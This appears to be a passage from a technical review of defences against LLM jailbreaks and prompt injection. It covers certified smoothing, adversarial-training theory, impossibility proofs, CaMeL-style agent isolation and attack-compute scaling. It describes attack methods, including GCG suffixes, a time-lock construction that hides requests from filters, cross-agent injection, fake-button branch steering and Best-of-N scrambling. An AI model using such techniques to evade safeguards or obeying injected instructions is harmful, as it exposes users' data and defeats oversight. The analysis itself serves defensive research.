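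This training should raise $p_A$, but it also teaches the model to refuse some harmless fragments, because the label stays the same even when the mask happens to hide everything harmful. The limit that Chen and colleagues derived for accurate detectors no longer applies to such a model, but the model may over-refuse. Cheng and colleagues measured usefulness mainly with multiple-choice questions, which wouldn't reveal over-refusal.

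### Checking the certificate for noise-augmented alignment

Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the system prompt or the chat template, and their method never hides those tokens. This assumption is reasonable when a company's server adds this text to each message, but not when the attacker runs the model on their own computer and can edit the whole input.

The threat model also allows the attacker to insert and delete tokens, but the proof compares two prompts position by position. Inserting one token at the beginning shifts every later token by one position, so the prompts may differ almost everywhere. The proof therefore covers only replacements and does not cover a suffix added by GCG.

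A more serious problem lies in the formula for the radius. As in RanMASK, if the method keeps $k$ of $N$ user tokens and the attacker replaces $r$ of them, a copy contains no replaced token with probability

$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The correct verdict must lead by more than twice the share of the other copies. With $p_B$ for the wrong verdict's original share of the vote, the condition is

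$$p_A - p_B > 2 - 2\rho .$$

Cheng and colleagues derive this condition, but their theorem and their program use $1-2\rho$ instead, which is lower by 1. With 70% of the tokens kept, $\rho$ is 0.3 for a single replacement. The correct threshold is then 1.4, and the difference between two shares of a vote can't exceed 1, so the method certifies nothing.

The table gives the largest possible radius under each condition for a long prompt, if all 100,000 sampled copies agree and the confidence level is 99.9%, as in the experiments. The last two columns come from Cheng and colleagues. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

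| User tokens kept | Correct condition | Printed condition | Reported median radius | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 7 | 8 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 13 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 1 | 26 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 10% | 6 | 90 | 28 | 34.2% |

The reported medians in the first two rows are higher than even the mistaken condition allows, and the reported averages against GCG at these settings, 14.6 and 18.4, are higher still. Other figures conflict at the 70% setting. Certified accuracy is 94.1% in the text but 89.4% in the main table, and accuracy on harmless tasks is 94.1% in one table but 67.9% in another, although both harmless-task figures supposedly come from MMLU.

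Cheng and colleagues also report that GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. That figure doesn't depend on the faulty formula, but an attack result doesn't prove robustness. Training on masked text may well be a good idea, but under the correct condition it yields a certificate only when the model sees less than half of the user's tokens.

### The suffix-length theorem

GCG takes longer to find long suffixes than short ones, so developers would benefit if training on short suffixes also protected against long ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt M$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length $M$. Doubling the training length would then cover attacks four times as long.

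They proved this for a model with a single attention layer and no non-linear functions. Its task is linear regression from examples in the prompt. The prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ for a hidden $w$, followed by a new $x$ whose $y$ the model must predict. The attacker adds $M$ more pairs and may move each $x$ in them by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. Because the exact worst case was too hard to analyse, Fu and colleagues replaced the adversarial loss with a simpler formula that is never smaller, and found the weights that minimise it. These weights contain the factor

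$$\big(\Gamma\Lambda + \epsilon^2\psi(M_{\text{train}})\,I\big)^{-1}, \qquad \psi(M) = \frac{M^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^2},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$ when $N$ is large. A longer training suffix increases $\psi$ and so shrinks the weights, which makes the prediction depend less on every example in the prompt, including the altered ones.

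The square-root rule follows from this shrinkage. For suffixes much shorter than the prompt, $\psi$ grows like $M^2/N^2$. The damage from an attack grows with $\psi(M_{\text{test}})$ and with the square of the weights, which fall like $1/\psi(M_{\text{train}})$. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, the resulting bound on the average squared error under attack is

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

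The last term has the same value for a training length of 10 and a test length of 100 as for 20 and 400, but that value isn't small: it is $N^2$ times an unknown constant. The bound is loose even without that term. Before simplification it includes $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, which is four times the average error of a model that ignores its prompt and always predicts zero, $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$. The theorem therefore describes how the bound scales, but doesn't establish that the trained model predicts well under attack.

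Fu and colleagues then trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on every model, with correlations above 0.7. This is only weak evidence for the square root, since any rule in which longer attack suffixes succeed more often and training on longer suffixes helps would produce such a correlation. The correlation was weak or absent for some other suffix attacks. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ.

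The practical result is more convincing than the exact rule. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks using suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in all experiments. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. Training with longer suffixes didn't consistently help against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR succeeded on 84% of requests before training and on 42% to 55% afterwards.

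### Why embedding perturbations help against text attacks

CAT trains on perturbed embeddings, yet the resulting models also resist attacks made of real tokens. To explain this, Fu and Wang added an embedding matrix $W$ to the same regression model. During training the attacker moves the embedding of every example by up to $\epsilon$. In the test the attacker instead moves the last $M$ original inputs by up to $\rho$, which stands for a distance here. With $\sigma_i$ for the singular values of $W$, the error under attack is at most

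$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

A larger $\epsilon$ in training lowers the bound on attacks against the original inputs. This is again due to shrinkage, since $\epsilon^2$ appears inside an inverse in the formula for the trained weights. In the extreme case, the model would ignore its examples, and the constant $O(1)$ is large enough to allow for that. Xhonneux and colleagues saw something similar in practice when some of their training settings made Gemma very robust but useless.

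Neither theorem gives a certified radius for a deployed model. The bounds concern an average over random regression problems, not every attack on a given prompt. They contain unspecified constants and apply only to one linear layer at the exact minimum of a surrogate loss. The theorems are better seen as hypotheses to test experimentally on larger models.

The experiments that accompany the embedding theorem provide little evidence for its predictions. Fu and Wang kept $\epsilon$ at 0.05 throughout, so they never tested whether a larger perturbation gives more robustness. They did vary the strength of their penalty on uneven singular values, which the theorem suggests should matter. As they raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 on Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate showed no clear trend, staying between 12% and 17% except for one jump to 30%. They suspect the optimiser rescales the gradients and so cancels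 much of the change.

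## Proved limits on defences, and guarantees that do not depend on counting edits

Certificates based on counting edits give no protection against an attacker who writes an entirely new prompt. Two groups of researchers have proved that, under strong assumptions, some defences must fail against some of these prompts. Others have found guarantees that hold for every prompt or every piece of untrusted data, by restricting what the system may output or do.

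### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two text generators:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+ .$$

$P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad generator before the model has read any prompt. Safety training lowers $\alpha$. A prompt $s$ then shifts the weights, because text that $P_-$ is more likely to write is evidence that $P_-$ is the generator at work. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad generator become

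$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

Wolf and colleagues assume that the two generators stay distinguishable. Each further sentence drawn from $P_-$ must raise the logarithm of the second ratio by more than $\beta$ on average, however long the text already is. Some prompt of $n$ sentences therefore multiplies the odds by at least $e^{\beta n}$. They score behaviour from −1 to 1 and assume that the average score of $P_-$ stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt. A prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$ then exists at a length of

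$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log 4\right)\ \text{sentences.}$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a million, $\beta$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. Training that makes the bad generator a thousand times rarer raises the result to 4.9, so five sentences are enough. Sampling 100 replies and returning the best-behaved one adds less than a sentence. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the prompt helps more, because the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction.

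The theorem assumes that the model contains a bad generator that a prompt can make dominant. The usual summary, that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour with positive probability, omits this premise. If a model writes a bad sentence once in a billion sentences, regardless of what came before, the behaviour has positive probability but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it contains no such generator. Whether real models contain one is an empirical question.

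Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract a bad generator from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted side of a trait such as agreeableness and used the copy's sentences as the prompt. The original model began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, and a standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism for attitudes that a model can pick up from context, but it is weaker evidence about detailed harmful instructions, because the model also needs knowledge to write those.

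The proof shows that a prompt exists but gives an attacker no practical way to find it through a website. The experimental prompts came from a fine-tuned copy, and making one requires the weights of the model or a similar one. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model, though a limit of a few sentences would make most assistants useless. Their theorem assumes that the system always returns one of the model's replies, so it doesn't cover a system that can withhold every reply.

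They also conjecture, with implications for adversarial training, that safety training may make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to tell apart from good behaviour. They measured a $\beta$ about five times larger for the chat model than for the model before safety training. If $\alpha$ fell from one in a thousand to one in a billion while $\beta$ rose from 1 to 5, the guaranteed prompt length would fall from 11 sentences to 5. This remains speculative because the measurements used stand-ins for the two generators.

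### Requests hidden from a filter

A developer who can't trust a model might put a filter in front of it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no filter works if it runs much faster than the model and accepts ordinary prompts. Their proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to write but can't be solved without a long series of steps, even with many processors.

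The standard example is to compute $r^{2^t}$ modulo $n$, where $n$ is the product of two primes. This takes $t$ squarings in a row, starting from $r$, unless you know the primes and can reduce the exponent first. With $n = 7\times 11 = 77$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, ten squarings give 16. The writer of the puzzle knows that powers of 2 repeat with period $6\times10=60$, so they can reduce the exponent $2^{10}$ to 4 and get $2^4=16$ at once. Real puzzles use primes far too large for anyone to find from $n$.

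The attack hides a harmful request in four steps:

1. The attacker writes a puzzle and encrypts the request with its solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts needs random digits to choose among possible next words. The attacker supplies these digits instead, and the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The target model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request.
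4. The model carries out the request.

A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. The attacker needs little computing power, because the model does the long calculation. But the attack only works on a model built to perform the third step, and Ball and colleagues call that model's behaviour contrived. An ordinary model would treat the prompt as the innocent text it appears to be. If the attacker added instructions for decoding it, the filter could detect and block them.

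The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a filter that uses little compute can make any untrusted model safe. It doesn't show that an attacker with limited means can defeat the filter on an existing chatbot. Ball and colleagues argue that constructions of this kind deserve attention anyway, because flaws that seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. The same weakness can also arise without a time-lock puzzle, because a capable model may be able to decode a request that a small filter can't.

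Two further theorems cover filters with much more computing power, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another theorem, on filters for the model's output, describes replies that look exactly like harmless ones but have harmful consequences that no efficient program can predict. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that have only black-box access to a model. This conclusion follows for the models they construct and is a reason for caution about others.

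### Domain certification

A company that runs a medical chatbot may not need to anticipate every hostile prompt if it can limit the replies to medicine. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, limit replies with a second, much smaller model, the guide, which they train only on text from the permitted domain. The guide does not receive the user's prompt, so the prompt cannot affect how the guide rates a given reply.

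Let $L(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the main model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $G(y)$ the probability that the guide gives to the same text. The method, VALID, draws a reply from the main model and returns it only if

$$L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN_y}\,G(y),$$

where $N_y$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $k$ sets how much more likely the main model may find each token than the guide does. If the reply fails the test, VALID draws another, up to $T$ times in all, and then abstains.

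The certificate follows directly. On any one try, the chance of drawing $y$ is $L(y\mid x)$. If $y$ passes the test, this chance is at most $2^{kN_y}G(y)$. If $y$ fails, the chance of returning it is zero. The same limit therefore holds in both cases, and adding up at most $T$ tries gives

$$\Pr[\text{the system returns } y\mid x]\;\le\; T\,2^{kN_y}\,G(y)\qquad\text{for every prompt } x .$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $x$. The attacker may write anything at any length, and the proof requires no assumption about how the main model works.

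For a 20-token reply with $k=5$ and $T=1$, the bound is $(32/1000)^{20}$, or about $10^{-30}$, if the reply is off topic and the guide gives each token a probability of one in a thousand. If the reply is on topic and the guide gives each token a probability of one in ten, the bound exceeds 1 and imposes no restriction.

Emde and colleagues tested a medical system that combined Llama-3-8B with a 184-million-parameter guide. They used answers to general-knowledge questions as off-topic examples. The table gives the score on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering test, when the bound on every off-topic example had to stay below a chosen limit. An answer counted only if the main model was right and VALID accepted the correct written answer.

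| Limit on each off-topic reply | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

These limits apply to each reply separately, but a company would want to limit the chance of any off-topic reply at all. Adding the bounds over all forbidden replies of 20 tokens gives $2^{100}$ times the guide's total chance of writing one of them. That total would have to be below about $10^{-32}$ to keep the result under 1%, which is hard to establish for any trained model. Emde and colleagues accept that they can't compute the sum, and report the worst single reply in a finite test set instead. The limits in the table therefore don't extend to off-topic replies outside that set.

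The method also can't be used to separate good advice from bad within the domain. Dangerous medical advice is still medical text, and a guide this small may give similar probabilities to two sentences with opposite meanings. Because the guide's probabilities don't depend on the prompt, it can also accept a reply that is on topic only when read without the prompt. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot that can properly answer "Once a year" to a question about tax returns could give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower.

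### Separating instructions from data

Domain certification is of little use to an assistant that handles email, calendars and payments, because its legitimate tasks have no single topic. But such an assistant can often decide what to do before it reads any untrusted text. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds a program that tracks where each piece of data came from.

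Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate CaMeL with a small task. A user wants the assistant to find Bob's email address in a team's messages and tell him about a meeting. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, the plan is:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
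send(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. In the first line, it fetches the messages. In the second, it passes them to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address. The interpreter stores the result and uses it in the third line. The privileged model never receives the messages.

Suppose a stranger posts a message telling AI systems to send them the user's files. Even if the quarantined model is fooled, it can only return a wrong address. The plan has no step that sends files, and nothing in the messages can add one. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. It holds however persuasive the injected text is, and it doesn't depend on a detector that an adaptive attacker could evade.

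The stranger could instead post a false address for Bob. The plan would run as written but send the message to the wrong person. To prevent this, CaMeL labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and checks a security policy before each tool call. A policy might forbid sending anything to an address that came from untrusted text. The interpreter can block the call or, as TechSpot reports, ask the user to confirm it. But in this task, Bob's real address also comes from the untrusted messages. The policy applies equally to both addresses, so the user has to check the address or give up the task.

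### The cost in completed tasks

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks (30%), compared with 59 (61%) for SecureClaw. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran undefended agents on the same 97 tasks. Agents built on four of their five models completed between 73% and 89%, and the weakest completed 23%. The two studies aren't a controlled comparison, so the gap can't be attributed to CaMeL alone. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's.

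Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up. The privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output before seeing that output, so it needs to know the format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found they had to add the format to the benchmark's tool descriptions to get reasonable results.

They also compared agents with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. For example, an ordinary agent that reads about a cancelled flight can decide to look for a hotel, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that case. Stronger models foresee more cases,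 which probably explains why their completion rates fell less.

### When agents instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator agent asked one agent to fetch job applications from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. The coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the second agent, which treated the whole instruction as trusted because the coordinator was its user. An injection hidden in the database therefore reached that agent's privileged model, which added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

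Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence another agent's instructions. The proof assumes that agents can pass on results freely. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, prevents this by requiring agents to send each other instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

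They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each configuration. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents had crossed from one agent to another in this way. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. The benchmark's attacks aren't adaptive, so the zero for undefended GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of robustness. The zeros for multi-CaMeL are more convincing because they agree with a proof, but the proof assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus*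 (2026) identifies cases that CaMeL's interpreter misses. For example, a value may keep its trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined it, a flaw that multi-CaMeL inherits.

### Attacks within the plan

Control-flow integrity also doesn't stop an attacker from influencing which of the planned steps the agent takes. This matters most for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because their plans need many branches to cover what might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and describes an attack called branch steering. A web page shows a fake button, the model that reads the screen reports it as real, and the agent follows a dangerous branch already in its plan.

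A later defence, COBRA, checks the requests that the agent sends to websites and tools. With an approved map of a site, it can allow one operation and forbid another on the same site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists the meaning of free text among the things COBRA can't yet check. An agent with permission to post a comment could therefore post a harmful one.

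CaMeLoT checks a plan for dangerous branches before the plan runs. It translates the plan into a diagram of all possible sequences of steps, then uses a standard verification program to test rules that apply to the whole sequence, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and revises the plan. The translation simplifies loops by allowing any number of repetitions, so CaMeLoT may reject safe plans. It also can't verify that the data used to choose among permitted paths is true.

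*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) names manipulated output and trust in the initial prompt as two other gaps in CaMeL. If the plan is only to summarize an email, instructions injected into the email can't make the assistant send money, but they can make the summary false, and the user may then act on it. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks or a stranger's instructions that the user unknowingly pastes into the request.

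## Experiments on the cost of attack and defence

Most attack studies report a success rate at one fixed budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can give the same score to a model that fails on the first attempt and one that fails on the tenth. Security engineers traditionally rate a system by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Several studies apply this idea to language models by varying the resources the attacker or defender uses and measuring how the success rate changes.

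### Attack compute against training compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues worked mainly with text classifiers in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), because a program can check whether an attack on a classifier succeeded. They used ten models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family released in 2023, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models classified text in six tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, and a seventh task tested whether chat models refused harmful requests. The attacks were GCG, random tokens, and BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time.

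Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. GCG succeeded on nearly all film reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Attack compute had a much more regular effect. With $\rho$ for the success rate and $\kappa$ for the compute spent on the attack, the results lay close to a straight line:

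$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b .$$

If $a$ were 0.5, spending 100 times as much would multiply an attacker's odds of success by 10, raising a 1% success rate to about 9%.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model with GCG, added 200 new attacks to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more compute in total. On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the compute used to train a Pythia model originally lowered the success rate of one GCG setting from 50% to under 10%. At that setting, attacking a single email took a tenth as much compute as all of the adversarial training.

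To see which side gains when both spend more, Howe and colleagues measured the compute $A$ that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the slope $s$ gives the exchange rate:

$$A \propto D^{\,s}.$$

The slope was below 1 at every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the compute the attacker needs. Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage at any fixed model size. But larger models were harder to attack for the same training compute, so they think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

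The forecast about larger models is the weaker of these two conclusions. Every step of an attack runs the target model, so attacking a larger model takes more compute even if it needs no more steps, but the defender also needs that extra compute for every ordinary request. The protection also depended on where the attack text appeared. Large models trained on suffixes kept most of their robustness when the text came 90% of the way through the prompt, but no model reliably kept it when the text came at the start.

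Other features of the comparison favour the attacker. It compares the compute needed to attack one input with the compute needed for training that protects all inputs, so an attacker who needs a new suffix for each email must run the attack again each time. The defender also used GCG for the inner search, which takes far more compute than searching among embeddings. Howe and colleagues suggest that a more efficient search could change the slopes in the defender's favour.

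### Cheap attacks on newer models

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much compute it takes to attack ten chat and base models, including some from the 2025 Qwen3 family. They compared GCG, PAIR and a set of eight fixed templates, such as role-play framings, that an attacker can apply without any search. The table gives the compute, in trillions of arithmetic operations per request, at which each attack first reached a 50% success rate on *HarmBench*. Each attack could take at most ten steps.

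| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates | Template success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 39 | 23 | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised training | Not reached | Not reached | 52 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after all training | 504 | 72 | 26 | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31 | 21 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 | 45 | 25 | 83% |

GCG took 20 times as much compute against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, and the templates took 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and takes about 15 times as much compute to run, which accounts for most of the increase for GCG. The totals also include an automatic grader with 8 billion parameters, whose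 compute hardly depends on the target's size. This is probably much of the reason the increase for the templates was so small. The success rates in the last column are better evidence that size did little to stop the templates.

Training affected how easily a model could be attacked more than its size did. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The later stages made it more useful but halved the cost of a template attack. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL had extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate within ten steps was lower on this model than on the standard version (75% compared with 98%), but GCG's was higher (67% compared with 36%), which a developer testing only with PAIR would have missed.

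A skilled attacker's costs would probably be lower than these, since none of the attacks was adapted to a defence. The costs are also hard to compare with earlier GCG results, which usually come from runs of 500 steps.

### Costs per request

A developer pays for adversarial training once, and the trained model then costs no more to run than before. Smoothing needs little or no training but multiplies the cost of every request by the number of altered copies. If training costs $T$, one run of the model costs $c$ and smoothing uses $n$ copies, adversarial training is cheaper after

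$$\frac{T}{(n-1)\,c}\ \text{requests.}$$

Suppose a detector takes 0.01 processor-seconds to judge one copy, and smoothing uses 1,000 copies per request. R2D2's training took 128 processor-hours, and smoothing would use more processor time than that after about 46,000 requests. CAT's training took 42 minutes, which smoothing would exceed after about 250 requests. At the low detection threshold that Chen and colleagues used, a defender may need 100,000 copies. One request would then take nearly 17 processor-minutes, and smoothing would exceed R2D2's training time after about 460 requests.

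This calculation leaves out the certificate that smoothing can provide, which adversarial training of a chatbot can't. Smoothing may therefore still be worth its price for a few requests where a mistake would be very serious.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. This also increases the compute used per request, but unlike smoothing, it tends to improve ordinary answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning also makes models harder to attack. It used two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks.

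In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, or take the correct answer and add 1 to it or multiply it by 7. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, and others used an attacker model that learned from up to 25 failures. Longer reasoning usually pushed the attacks' success rate towards zero, though the rate sometimes rose at first, because a model that reasons very little may fail to follow even the attacker's instructions. Longer reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in web pages, to zero in most settings.

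More reasoning helped much less when the rule was unclear. An attacker model rewrote harmful requests to remove any sign of bad intent, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame the grader, which counted some replies as harmful although OpenAI's policy allowed them. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the model was robust if graders can't agree on what counts as a violation, and more reasoning can't settle a case that the policy leaves open.

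Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the averages at the three middle levels ranged only from 15.6 to 16.8. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and about 20% at each of the top three, so most of the benefit against reused prompts came from the first increases in reasoning.

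An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

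*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. When the attacker could access the intermediate steps, however, longer reasoning made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training. If so, extra reasoning makes adversarial training more valuable but is a poor substitute for it.

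### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also just try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. For a success rate of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts,

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63 .$$

A tester who stopped after 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of seeing no success at all.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If an attacker keeps sending the same text to a model that always gives the same reply, 1,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over many attempts is meaningful only if the attempts really differ, and recommends reporting how many distinct replies they produced. Attempts are also not independent if the provider closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, because early failures then prevent later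 attempts.

The 63% figure also depends on every request having the same chance of success. If 1% of requests instead succeed on a tenth of attempts and the other 99% never succeed, the average success rate is still 0.1% per attempt. But after 1,000 attempts at each request, the attacker has broken only 1% of requests.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how an attack's success rate grows with the number of attempts. Their program randomly scrambles letters and changes capitals in a harmful request and sends up to 10,000 versions. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of that year, it succeeded on 41% of 159 requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. If all requests had been equally easy and all attempts independent, the success rate would have risen from 41% after 100 attempts to more than 99% after 1,000. The much slower growth suggests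 that requests differ widely in difficulty.

Hughes and colleagues described the growth with the curve

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = a N^{-b}.$$

A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the attack success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

### Forecasting attack risk

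Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built the differences between requests into the forecast. They give each request its own success rate and assume that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After many attempts, the requests that remain unbroken are mostly those with very low success rates. The share of unbroken requests then falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is smaller if more of the requests are very hard to break. From the success rate $R_n$ after $n$ attempts, the forecast for $N$ is

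$$R_N \approx 1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If an attack breaks 40% of requests within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the formula predicts 70% after 1,000. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to forecast the success rate at 1,000. They give the average error as 1.66 percentage points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that a random-character attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than a trained attacker model on single attempts but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

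In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the exponent stays constant. His model assumes that the logarithms of the success rates follow a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution does, so progress speeds up on a logarithmic scale. With his fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model predicts that about 37% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, when the exponent is near 0.5. If the exponent stayed there, about 4% would remain after 10,000 attempts, but in his model it rises to about 1.5 and only 0.4% remain. A rising exponent might explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. Biroli tested his forecasts on open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to embeddings, and those made from 100 attempts held up at 10,000.

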